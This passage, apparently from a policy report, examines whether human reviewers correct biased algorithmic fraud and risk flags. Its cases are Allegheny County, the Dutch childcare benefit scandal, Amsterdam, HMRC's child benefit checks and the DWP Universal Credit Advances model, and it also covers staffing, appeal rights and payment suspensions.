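Cheng and colleagues found that if the county had followed the tool and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under staff's actual decisions. The county then told them that their data contained errors, such as duplicate identifiers for the same child. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The last column below divides the rate for Black children by the rate for white children, as DWP does for its relative likelihoods.

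| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |

Staff therefore removed about 60% of the gap that the tool would have produced on its own. This is the best evidence from any welfare system that human review can correct a biased score. But the county never meant the tool to work alone, so Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the comparison is purely theoretical. The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off, and a score of 15 gives the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, although staff did better than the tool at all of them. In the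 corrected data, using the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, whereas staff investigated about 47%, so the two policies differ in more than their fairness.

The table also shows that staff undid the extra gap the tool would have added, but the gap in their own decisions hardly changed.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger change. In their study of 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, the gap was 10.9 points before the county introduced the tool and fell by 3.3 points afterward. Most of the change was among high-risk reports, where the default is to investigate, so the tool seems to have made staff more consistent. Two of the three researchers also helped write the tool's 2017 development report, which is a reason for some caution. Their method assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and they report that earlier trends fit this.

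The two studies disagree partly because Stapleton and colleagues count children from 2015 onwards, while Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports from 2010 onwards. The gap may have shrunk by almost a third or barely at all, but neither study found that it grew.

*Better Together?* studied staff outside Allegheny who saw a score, and found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed among low-risk children instead. The study included few Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that it also tested the effect of information alone, whereas Allegheny combined the score with a default decision that stands unless someone objects. Such a default may change decisions as much as the score does.

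Interviews suggest how screeners corrected the tool. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a screener who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. The tool used criminal history as an input, so the prison term might have raised the score. But the researchers interviewed only 13 staff, in 2021, about a newer version of the tool than the one the statistics cover.

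It is unclear whether the staff were also more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%, and the researchers withdrew their conclusion that the tool was more accurate. They judged accuracy by whether a child was later removed from home or reported again, which an investigation can influence. DWP has a similar problem when it uses its reviewers' refusals to judge the model.

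### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, they received no information about why the model had given someone a high score.

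The authority suspended payments to the parents it selected, who then had to prove they were entitled to the money. Until 2019 it also took an all-or-nothing approach to the law. Parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit, so someone who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021.

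Staff who know that an application is high-risk, but not why, can't tell which facts to check. They can only ask for all the paperwork, and a parent with an ordinary gap in it then looks like a fraudster, which seems to confirm the score. The all-or-nothing approach made this much worse, because even a careful official who found a small discrepancy had to impose a large debt.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Many parents came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childminding agency, and the harsh reading of the law applied to parents regardless of how they had been selected. The scandal shows how much damage a review can do when it starts from suspicion, but not how much of that damage better-informed staff would have prevented.

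As in the Dutch system, DWP's reviewers don't know why the model referred a request. But DWP doesn't tell them which requests are high-risk, and it mixes in control cases, so they have less reason to assume guilt. A refused advance also does not leave the claimant with a debt.

### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model used 15 data points to select applications for social assistance that needed further investigation, and a city enforcement employee checked the ones it flagged, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The city revised the model after tests revealed bias, but some biases remained in a live pilot, including against women, and the city scrapped the model, according to the Rainforest Journalism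 Fund.

The pilot gives more evidence about the model than about the staff who checked its flags. Still, Amsterdam had a human check, as DWP does, and did not consider that enough reason to keep a model with biased referrals. DWP put its human safeguards first among its reasons for keeping the Advances model. Amsterdam's experience also suggests that a retrained model can look fairer in tests than it is with new applicants, so DWP will need to measure the fairness of its retrained model on live requests.

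### HMRC's child benefit checks

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. In 2024 it piloted a scheme to find claimants who had moved abroad, and it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The Home Office matched HMRC's records with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that HMRC knew travel data could not prove where someone lived. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like emigration. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family that HMRC flagged after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home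 by ferry might seem never to have returned.

In the pilot, experienced staff therefore looked first at records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. If a claimant still had a UK job, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. This removed 527 of the 4,183 cases. HMRC suspended payments in the other 3,656 and found that 61% of those claimants were not entitled.

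Experienced staff were not available in time for the expansion, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided the PAYE check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. By October 2025 it had suspended payments to 23,794 families, who had to prove that they lived in the UK to get the money back.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated any of these decisions. A member of staff suspended each payment, using guidance, so HMRC could truthfully have said, as DWP does, that a person made every decision. Staff also knew what the flag meant, because every case came from the same travel data. Claimants were still not protected, because staff no longer looked for evidence of a UK job until after the payment had stopped.

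HMRC's count of families whose child benefit it wrongly stopped has changed several times. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported the January figure of about 17,000, when HMRC had classed 1,109 claimants as ineligible and 5,600 cases were still open. In March HMRC said it had found errors in how it recorded the results, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The latest figures, in a September letter from HMRC's chief executive to the Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026), show that by 27 July HMRC had found about 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases open. So about 61% of the families whose payments it stopped were entitled to them, compared with the 71% implied by the January figure.

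Neither total is exact. When the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. Some of the 14,400 may therefore not have been entitled. The ineligible total may include people who were entitled, because HMRC treated people who did not reply as having left the country. The 5,600 cases still open in January were all people who had not replied, and they would make up about 60% of the final ineligible total if HMRC ended all their claims. Not replying is reasonable evidence that someone has moved abroad, but a person who missed the letter would not have replied either.

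The errors were more common in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out from Belfast and return through Dublin and over the land border, which leaves no record of their return. HMRC cleared 744 of the 826 claimants it had suspended there, or 90%, against about 60% elsewhere. Staff corrected these mistakes only after the families had lost their payments. HMRC later excluded Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland from the checks, which prevented these errors before any review.

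The burden of proof was also unequal. People who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, whatever their nationality, while people who had gone elsewhere received a six-page one. The longer letter probably fell hardest on EU citizens living in the UK, who have more reason to travel to those countries, but HMRC has not published outcomes by nationality. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reported that a father who had made a short trip to Ireland for his sister's funeral was told that restoring his payments could take up to ten weeks after he sent his documents.

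HMRC learned of the problem mainly from claimants' phone calls, which rose sharply in October. Its count of complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, and by April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 people. A department that judged its reviews by complaints or compensation would have missed the problem. Claimants who face a short delay to an advance have even less reason to complain, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that DWP's referrals are fair.

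Outside approval did not protect claimants either. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing after a pilot that included the PAYE check. Operational staff dropped the check at a workshop in May 2025, and HMRC did not tell the board, whose remit covered the data but not how HMRC used it. DWP could also drop safeguards described in its documents, such as the control cases, if nobody outside the department checks that they are still in use.

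HMRC now does the PAYE check first and gives people a month to reply before it suspends anything. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases that closed first under the new process were ineligible, compared with 39% in the earlier round. This is early evidence from a small part of the 4,100 cases opened, but it suggests that HMRC can protect more entitled families without catching a smaller share of people who should not be paid. HMRC estimates that the first round saved £60 million, but it was a mistake to act on the data before checking them.

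### How DWP's process compares

The conditions below were present where staff corrected flags well, and several were missing where they did not. But these systems differ in too many ways for anyone to tell what made review work.

| Condition | Evidence from other systems | DWP's advances process |
|---|---|---|
| Staff look before the authority acts | Allegheny did this; HMRC's first expansion and the Dutch authority did not | Mostly met: no existing payment stops, but the advance waits |
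| Staff can check the flag against other records | Screeners had full case files; HMRC's pilot staff had tax records | Probably met, but DWP does not say which records reviewers use |
| Staff know the work well | Screeners had done the job without a score; HMRC used temporary staff | Unknown |
| Staff can act on cases that were not flagged | Screeners decided on low-scoring reports too | Met only for the control cases |
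| Outsiders can compare decisions with other evidence | Allegheny gave researchers its data | Not met |

DWP does best on timing because its reviewers decide before any money goes out, although a referral holds back an advance that the system would otherwise have paid automatically. If DWP treated a referral as HMRC treated a travel match, and refused the advance until the claimant proved their case, most of the people it turned away would be honest. HMRC defended immediate suspension by citing the 61% of the pilot's enquiries that found an ineligible claim. The equivalent share for the Advances model is probably between 6% and 22%.

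It is harder to judge whether hiding the flag helps. Allegheny's screeners saw a score and still corrected some of its errors, perhaps because they had formed a view before they saw it. DWP's reviewers never see a score, which should protect their independence at least as well. But HMRC's staff could test a flag because they knew the reason for it. If the data suggested that a claimant was abroad, a UK payslip was strong evidence that they weren't. A DWP reviewer who doesn't know which detail led to the referral has to check everything or guess. DWP could keep the score hidden and still give reviewers a fixed list of facts to verify for every request, including the controls.

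DWP's reviewers are also less able than Allegheny's screeners to narrow a gap between groups. Allegheny's screeners can narrow it by investigating white families they think the tool has underrated and leaving alone Black families they think it has overrated. DWP's reviewers cannot bring in people the model missed, apart from the controls. DWP could therefore probably expect less than Allegheny's 60% reduction, even if its reviewers were just as skilled. In DWP's own figures, review barely narrows the gap for non-UK nationals.

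DWP could meet the last condition most easily. Allegheny told the public about the fault in its tool and gave researchers the scores and decisions to study it. When their first analysis used flawed data, the county sent them better data and they changed their findings. DWP has not given outside researchers the equivalent records for advances, so nobody can check its reviewers' work in the same way.

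## What staffing and error records show about the time and care a review gets

DWP has not given outside researchers the records they would need to check its reviewers' decisions, but its figures on staffing and mistakes offer indirect evidence. Reviewers who lack the time to compare a claimant's details with other records or ask for a missing document have to rely on what is already in the file, on habit, or on the fact that the case was referred. A staff shortage can also make claimants wait longer before a reviewer clears them.

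DWP withholds the scale of use from its transparency record and enters "N/A" for training, so the record is little help here. The best staffing figures come from Targeted Case Review, where different staff do longer checks on existing claims.

### More referrals for the same staff

An invented example shows how the referral threshold affects waiting times. Ten reviewers work seven hours a day and spend 21 minutes on each request, so they can decide 200 a day. They keep up when the model refers 180 a day. DWP then lowers the threshold to catch more fraud, and the model refers 220 a day. If reviewers still spend 21 minutes on each request, the backlog grows by 20 a day.

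| | Original threshold | Lower threshold, same time per review | Lower threshold, shorter reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals a day | 180 | 220 | 220 |
| Time per review | 21 minutes | 21 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Wait after 20 working days | Under a day | 2 days | Under a day |
| Wait after 100 working days | Under a day | 10 days | Under a day |

Most people in the longer queue are honest. Suppose reviewers refuse 18 of the original 180 requests. The 40 extra requests have lower scores, so perhaps only two of them deserve refusal. More than 90% of the people who wait ten days would then get their advance, and DWP would have delayed them all to stop two more frauds a day.

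Reviewers could prevent the backlog by spending two minutes less on each request. This would not show up in the median delay, the only measure of speed in DWP's transparency record. Control cases also take up reviewers' time. If DWP made half the queue controls to make reviewers less suspicious, these ten reviewers would have time for only 100 high-risk requests a day.

### The people who do the checks

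DWP's fraud, error and debt teams had about 13,600 staff in March 2025, according to the National Audit Office. DWP had recruited 1,400 extra counter-fraud staff by May 2024, and the minister promised up to 3,000 more in her October 2026 parliamentary answer. She did not say whether any of them would review advances.

Targeted Case Review has grown much faster. The figures below come from the National Audit Office and DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Agent numbers are full-time equivalents.

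| | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 946 | 3,039 | 6,061 |
| Reviews completed | 24,180 | 202,130 | 923,630 |
| Reviews per agent per day, expected | Not set | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| Reviews per agent per day, actual | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Share of reviews that found an error | 32% | 24% | 20% |

In 2023-24 DWP concluded that it could not recruit enough agents for the reviews while also hiring the work coaches and other staff it needed to run a growing benefits system. It was already short of work coaches, who help claimants find jobs, and had cut the support they gave, according to the National Audit Office's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants*. DWP therefore hired a contractor, TP, which had about 2,600 agents on the reviews by January 2025.

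DWP's *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments* (2025) reports 2,500 extra staff between July 2024 and February 2025, bringing the total to 5,930. About two in five agents had therefore been in the job for less than eight months. The programme's workload is also set to grow, since officials told MPs in December 2025 that they had funding to continue the reviews for another year and extend them to Pension Credit, according to the UK Parliament record.

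TP's agents cannot decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit, so they pass cases that need such a decision to DWP staff. A DWP spokesperson could therefore truthfully tell IBTimes UK that a member of its staff always decides. But that person may be working from a case that an agent has already investigated and believes to be wrong. How much this second look protects claimants depends on whether the official examines the evidence again or mostly accepts the agent's view.

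DWP trained TP's agents, and its staff regularly visit TP's sites. It told the auditors that it had learned from the way TP tracks and measures quality, so it probably has some data on how well agents carry out these reviews. But the five performance measures the auditors examined were staffing, productivity, cases completed, the share of claims found to be incorrect, and savings. None of these would show that an agent had wrongly cut an honest person's payment, and such a mistake would make the last two look better.

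### How long a review takes

Assuming a seven-hour day, agents spent about 12 hours on each Targeted Case Review in 2023-24 and about six and a half in 2024-25. Meanwhile, the share of reviews that found an error fell from 24% to 20%. Agents may have missed more errors because they were working faster. But they may also have become more efficient with experience, and a much larger programme may have had to include less suspicious claims. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

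A specialist DWP team checks a random sample of claims for the department's annual fraud and error statistics. In 2024-25 the team found errors in 24% of the Universal Credit claims it checked. Agents found errors in only 20% of the claims they reviewed, even though DWP had picked most of those because they seemed likely to be wrong. DWP told the National Audit Office that the specialist team counts errors of little more than 10p, whereas agents look for larger ones. Either that difference or agents missing errors could explain the whole gap. DWP could find out whether agents miss errors by asking the specialist team to re-check some claims that agents had closed as correct.

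A review of an advance is probably much shorter than a Targeted Case Review, which checks an existing claim. DWP spent £358 million on about 1.15 million Targeted Case Reviews, or roughly £310 each. The Advances model has saved an estimated £4.4 million over three years. If reviewers refused 6% to 22% of its high-risk referrals, a range inferred from DWP's other figures, the model saved about £40 to £140 per referral. DWP would therefore lose money if it checked each advance request as thoroughly as an existing claim, unless the checks also deterred a lot of fraud.

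Reviews of advances don't have to be hurried, though. Targeted Case Review costs roughly £40 per hour of an agent's time, so at the same rate an hour spent on each high-risk advance would about pay for itself even at the bottom of that range. The model refers at most about 40,000 high-risk requests a year, or 160 per working day, which 23 full-time reviewers could handle at an hour each. Control cases and requests flagged by other fraud controls would add to the work, but DWP could probably staff careful reviews with a small part of its fraud workforce.

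Reviewers also need access to the evidence. DWP says they look at "all available and relevant information", but the National Audit Office found that DWP's IT systems do not let staff see everything it holds about a claimant at once. At one service centre, auditors saw that staff could record an address in several formats, which made it harder to match records for the same person. Universal Credit runs on more modern systems than some older benefits, so reviewers of advances may have fewer of these problems. A rushed reviewer is still less likely to search a second system for a record that would clear the claimant.

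DWP previously cut the first meeting between a Universal Credit claimant and a work coach from 50 minutes to 30. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *People risk being pushed into poverty by DWP’s continuing unacceptably poor service*, the government later acknowledged that it had no quantitative evidence of the change's effect. DWP replied that work coaches can be flexible about the length of meetings.

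### Mistakes in DWP's own records

DWP records an incorrect payment as official error if it, a local council or HMRC caused the mistake and nobody outside that body materially contributed. Official error overpayments rose from £0.8 billion in 2023-24 to £1.0 billion in 2024-25, and underpayments from £1.1 billion to £1.2 billion, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. The National Audit Office reported that official error overpayments reached £1.1 billion in 2025-26.

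Some of this growth came from higher spending on benefits. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports that official-error overpayments were 0.4% of spending in 2025-26, about the same as the year before. For Universal Credit the rate was 0.8%, or £610 million, and had been stable for five years. These figures are not evidence that DWP's staff are generally careless.

The official error statistics are also weak evidence about the staff who review advances. DWP does not treat an advance as part of the benefit itself, so it leaves advances out of the checks behind these statistics. If a reviewer wrongly refuses someone an advance, that person has not been paid the wrong amount of Universal Credit, so the mistake does not add to official error, however often it happens.

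DWP also decides who was at fault for an overpayment. When claimants wrongly declare their income from other benefits, DWP sometimes classes the overpayment as the claimant's error, even though its own records show what they receive. The National Audit Office has argued since 2018-19 that these are official errors. DWP estimated that it overpaid £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to take such income into account.

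The Public Accounts Committee found that DWP's work on the root causes of fraud and error had focused on claimants rather than officials. If DWP looks less closely at why its staff make mistakes, it is less likely to notice a habit that leads reviewers to refuse honest claimants.

Civil penalty records are closer to a reviewer's job, because they concern decisions against individuals. DWP withdrew almost 200 of these non-criminal fines, issued between 2023 and 2025, because of procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026). A procedural error does not mean the person did nothing wrong, and an error rate can't be calculated without the total number of fines. But DWP had penalised some people without enough evidence, which is the mistake a human decision is supposed to prevent.

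### Careful staff and wrong guidance

Staff can also reach the wrong decision by following instructions. Carer's Allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone, as long as their earnings stay under a limit. DWP acknowledged in *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* that, from April 2015 to September 2025, its guidance on averaging irregular earnings was unclear and did not accurately reflect the law.

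How staff average a carer's earnings matters because a carer who earns a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole allowance. Until April 2025 the limit was £151. If a carer earned £130 one week and £160 the next, their average was £145, which was under the limit. But if an official treated the weeks separately, the carer had earned too much in the second week and had to repay that week's allowance.

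DWP is now reviewing more than 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, or roughly one in eight. The Public Accounts Committee heard that identifying everyone affected would take around two years, and blamed a lack of coordinated leadership for letting the problem persist. Nation.Cymru's *Estimated 25,000 unpaid carers to have debts cut or cancelled* reports that Liz Sayce's independent review found "systemic flaws" that kept many carers from reporting their earnings properly.

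Even without a machine-learning model, officials who followed the guidance could have created debts that the law did not support for as long as ten years. More time per case would not have helped much, because an official who checked their work against the guidance would have found it correct. Reviewers of advances may have much better guidance, but outsiders cannot tell because DWP has refused to release its training manuals.

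### What a one-day turnaround shows

DWP could reasonably reply that these mistakes happened in other parts of the department, and that the staff who review advances usually finish within a day. A Carer's Allowance debt is very different from a decision on a loan, and the months-long suspensions of 2021-22 came from teams that dealt with whole claims. The median delay is also good evidence that advance requests do not usually wait in a long queue. According to the transparency record, it is similar to the delay for requests that other fraud controls pick out, so the model does not seem to have created its own backlog.

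But the median covers a whole year, so it could hide a backlog. If reviews took ten days for four months and one day for the rest of the year, the annual median would still be one day. DWP's figures have also missed long waits before. The Public Accounts Committee heard of people who had waited more than a year for a decision on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and DWP told it that such cases were not showing up in its figures.

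A fast decision isn't necessarily careful, either. The National Audit Office noted that referred claimants have to provide more evidence, and people in a Targeted Case Review get two weeks to do this. If half of all approved advances are delayed by a day or less, those claimants either responded very quickly or did not have to provide much. That speed is fine when the file is enough to clear someone, but it would be more worrying if reviewers refused people just as quickly, because those people may need time to find a document or explain a discrepancy.

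### Time per review and agreement between reviewers

DWP's transparency record omits two figures that would show much more about the quality of these reviews. One is how long reviewers spend on a request, as distinct from how long the claimant waits. A request can wait a day and then get five minutes of review. Ideally, DWP would publish this time separately for refusals and approvals, because a rushed review harms an honest claimant most when it ends in refusal.

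The other measure is how often two reviewers reach the same decision. DWP would need to report this carefully, because overall agreement can be high even when refusals are unreliable. If two reviewers independently decided the same 1,000 requests and each refused 100, they would agree on 800 even if they never refused the same request.

| | Second reviewer refuses | Second reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
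| First reviewer refuses | 50 | 50 |
| First reviewer approves | 50 | 850 |

The two reviewers agree on 900 of the 1,000 requests, or 90%. But the second reviewer would have approved half the advances that the first refused. Two people who each refused 100 requests at random would still agree about 82% of the time, because each would approve most requests. DWP should therefore publish how often a second reviewer confirms a refusal, as well as the overall agreement rate.

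Reviewers could often agree with each other and still be wrong. Two officials who applied the old Carer's Allowance guidance in the same way would have made the same mistake. An outside check of a sample of refusals would catch such errors only if the assessors also checked whether the reviewers' instructions matched the law.

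## What checks and suspensions cost claimants who are cleared

DWP's argument that a biased referral does little harm depends on honest people losing very little while staff check them. How much they lose varies by route. An honest person who asks for an advance usually gets it a day late. Some people whose Universal Credit DWP suspended in 2021 and 2022 went without it for months. A Targeted Case Review takes up a claimant's time even when it finds nothing wrong, and DWP carries out far more of these than reviews of advances.

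### What the one-day median leaves out

DWP reports a median wait of one day for advances that the model flagged and that were then approved, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control flagged.

Almost half of the people in the flagged group could still have waited longer than a day, and that wait could have been two days or four weeks. The two invented patterns below each cover 1,000 approved requests and have the same median.

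| Wait for payment | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 300 | 300 |
| 1 day | 600 | 300 |
| 3 days | 100 | 250 |
| 10 days | 0 | 100 |
| 25 days | 0 | 50 |
| Median wait | 1 day | 1 day |
| Average wait | 0.9 days | 3.3 days |

In pattern B, 150 of the 1,000 people wait ten days or more. DWP's other figures suggest that reviewers clear between 8,000 and 37,000 high-risk requests a year, so pattern B would mean roughly 1,200 to 5,600 waits of that length a year. DWP could show which pattern is closer to the truth by publishing the 99th percentile, the wait that 99% of people do not exceed. It would be three days in pattern A and 25 days in pattern B.

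DWP's median wait leaves out honest people whom reviewers wrongly refused, but including them would hardly change it. Suppose the model refers 1,000 honest people, and reviewers approve 960 of them after a day and wrongly refuse the other 40, who then wait 30 days for their first Universal Credit payment. The median for all 1,000 is still one day, but the 40 account for 1,200 of the 2,160 days of waiting, or 56%. If reviewers make even a few mistakes, most of the harm may fall on people whom DWP's figure does not cover.

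A short wait can also matter more to these claimants than to most borrowers. Under *The Social Security (Payments on Account of Benefit) Regulations 2013* (2013), DWP can pay an advance only to someone in "financial need", which means a serious risk of damage to the health or safety of the claimant, their partner or their children. DWP seems to apply this test loosely, because it tells people they can apply for help with bills or other costs, and it paid 1.4 million advances in a year. Many of those people could probably have waited another day, but a day's delay harms someone with no food in the house much more than someone with a phone bill to pay, and a median does not show that difference.

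### No right of appeal against a refusal

DWP states in its transparency record that payment decisions on advances "can be appealed as standard". This appears to be wrong for refused advances. Under the November 2024 version of a schedule to the benefit regulations, *Decisions against which no appeal lies*, claimants cannot appeal against decisions made under the rules on payments on account, which include advances, unless the decision is about recovering the money.

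| DWP's decision | Can the claimant appeal to a tribunal? |
|---|---|
| To refuse an advance | No |
| To deduct an advance from later payments | Yes |
| To suspend Universal Credit payments | No |
| To refuse or end a Universal Credit claim | Yes |

A claimant who gets an advance can dispute how DWP takes it back, but one who is refused cannot ask a tribunal to decide whether they should have had it. DWP has therefore described a protection that refused claimants do not have, unless it meant appeals about entitlement, staff use "appeal" to mean asking a colleague to look again, or the law changed in the 13 months before DWP published the record.

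Their remaining options are weaker:

- **Ask again.** DWP allows a further request, but it does not say whether reviewers explain their refusals. Someone who doesn't know what was wrong with the first request may send the same one again.
- **Wait for a decision on the Universal Credit claim.** Before that decision, DWP must judge whether the person is likely to be entitled. Once it has awarded the benefit, that doubt should disappear, but the first payment may then be only days away.
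- **Complain, or ask an MP to help.** Either may persuade DWP to reconsider, but neither obliges it to.
- **Seek judicial review.** A court would consider whether DWP acted lawfully. It would not normally decide whether the person should have the money, and a case about an average loan of £570 could easily last longer than the wait for the first payment.

If DWP refuses someone's whole claim, they can appeal, but under the 2013 regulations DWP cannot pay them an advance of the benefit until the appeal is over.

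The lack of appeals weakens DWP's case for human review. An appeal would let someone outside DWP correct a reviewer's mistake, and tribunal results would give some independent evidence of how often reviewers are wrong. When claimants don't appeal, only DWP routinely learns anything about wrongful refusals, and it counts them as correct referrals.

### Claimants whose payments stopped for months

In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor led a Commons debate on the Risk Review Team, the DWP unit that checked Universal Credit claims marked as a high fraud risk. She said that 29 of her constituents had come to her after DWP suspended their payments for up to 11 months with little explanation. All 29 were Bulgarian nationals, according to Stevens.

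He also describes a client of the Child Poverty Action Group who had settled status, a permanent right to live in the UK. DWP suspended her payments because it doubted whether she had been entitled to Universal Credit in an earlier period, when she held only the temporary status that comes before settled status. DWP took six weeks to ask her for any information. She replied within days, attended appointments, asked for updates more than 30 times and involved her MP. Six months later, DWP had still not restarted her payments.

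On this account, DWP's doubt was about past payments, so stopping her current ones did little to resolve it. DWP could have kept paying her while it checked the earlier period.

DWP's guidance should have limited this harm. It told staff not to suspend payments if doing so would cause hardship, and recommended that they review suspensions within a month. The suspension letter usually invited claimants to get in touch if the suspension would cause hardship, but it left this out in suspected fraud cases, so those claimants were less likely to learn that hardship could end a suspension.

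DWP told MPs that its staff took care to identify vulnerable people before suspending payments, provided interpreters, and restarted payments as soon as they had established entitlement. It also said it had no data on the average length of a suspension, so it could not show that long suspensions were rare.

It did publish some totals for the Risk Review Team. The figures below come from Stevens, Currie and Spring and Public Law Project.

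| Date | Claims suspended since May 2020 | Suspensions lifted | Share lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 174,000 | 5,346 | 3.1% |
| September 2022 | 177,638 | 7,221 | 4.1% |
| March 2023 | 188,119 | 7,221 | 3.8% |

These figures do not prove that the team was almost always right. DWP created it to stop organised criminals exploiting the relaxed checks of the pandemic, and a gang using stolen identities would probably not answer questions about its claims. But a suspension that DWP had not lifted could also belong to an honest person who was still waiting, or to one whose claim DWP closed because they missed a message. HMRC treated people who did not reply to its child benefit checks as having left the country, and DWP may have made similar assumptions about claimants who did not reply.

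Between February and September 2022, the team suspended about 3,600 more claims and lifted almost 1,900 suspensions. Some of the claimants it cleared had probably been waiting since before February. The total number of lifted suspensions then stayed at 7,221 for six months, while the team suspended another 10,500 claims. The team is unlikely to have cleared nobody in that time, so DWP may have given out an old figure.

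If 7,221 is correct, these people still fared much worse than claimants who wait for an advance. If each lost only 30 days of payments, together they would have gone without income for about 217,000 days. Advance claimants cleared by reviewers would wait at most about 37,000 days a year in total if each waited one day. DWP can pay a cleared claimant the missing money later, but this does not reverse an eviction or remove the interest on a loan taken out to buy food.

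The total number of suspensions was larger than these figures show. Public Law Project, citing DWP's accounts, reports that the wider Enhanced Review Team, which includes the Risk Review Team, made 425,510 suspensions between May 2020 and March 2023. When an MP asked how many of the wider team's cases DWP had closed, reinstated or kept suspended, it replied that the data were not available.

### Whether a machine-learning model caused the suspensions

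The Advances model almost certainly did not cause the 29 cases, although they are often cited in arguments about DWP's use of AI. The model went live in May 2022, four months after the debate, and it scores requests for loans, not claims that DWP is already paying. Currie and Spring report that, in reply to a freedom of information request in 2023, DWP said the Risk Review Team used data matching and not the Advances model. Data matching compares a claimant's details with other records and flags differences, which does not require a model that learns from past cases.

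It is less clear whether machine learning played any part. DWP's intelligence service said in 2020 that it was assessing the risk of fraud in 84 categories, and by March 2022 it had more than 600 data-matching rules. Stevens could not establish whether DWP had started using its planned automated risk scores. In its legal letter, the Work Rights Centre alleged that machine learning helped to select claims for suspension, but acknowledged that its knowledge was "necessarily limited". DWP later said that it had only the Advances model in use at scale, which suggests that machine learning was not involved.

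The nationality of the 29 claimants does not prove that a learned bias was involved either. Public Law Project said that most of the people who came to the Work Rights Centre about suspensions held settled or pre-settled status, and that DWP had asked most of them to prove it. A simple rule that flags doubts about immigration status would single out EU nationals without any machine learning, because British citizens do not need that status. The IMA also received information suggesting that suspensions might disproportionately affect some groups of EU nationals.

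It makes little difference to a family with no income whether a simple rule or a trained model flagged their claim, but it matters for judging the Advances model. The suspensions are strong evidence that DWP's checks can cause serious harm, but very weak evidence about what happens to people this model refers.

### The end of routine suspension

Neil Couling told MPs in January 2024 that DWP had stopped suspending "all the cases" it was checking, in response to what claimants and politicians had told it (Work and Pensions Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). He said staff now checked cases as quickly as they could and suspended payments if the claimant did not respond.

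His answer partly confirmed an allegation the Work Rights Centre made a few months later, that DWP had stopped people's payments before anyone had properly reviewed their claims. He did not say whether a computer or a member of staff had stopped the payments. Either way, the careful human review came after the claimant had lost the money, so it could end the harm but not prevent it.

Couling did not say that a model had selected the suspended cases. The MP had introduced his question as one about machine learning, but he went on to ask about any claim that needed more checking. The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* presented the change as the end of routine suspensions of claims flagged by an AI fraud detector. That reading was understandable, given the MP's introduction and a 2023 Guardian graphic, *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit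 claims for fraud*, which had shown DWP pausing payments while a person reviewed claims with high scores.

He also did not say when the change had happened, and the BBC asked DWP to confirm the date. He said DWP could make the change because it had caught up with its Covid-era backlogs, which suggests the long suspensions were partly a result of staff shortages. DWP protected itself against fraud by suspending payments while cases queued, so honest claimants went without money while they waited. If the backlog returned, DWP would again have a reason to suspend people before reviewing their cases.

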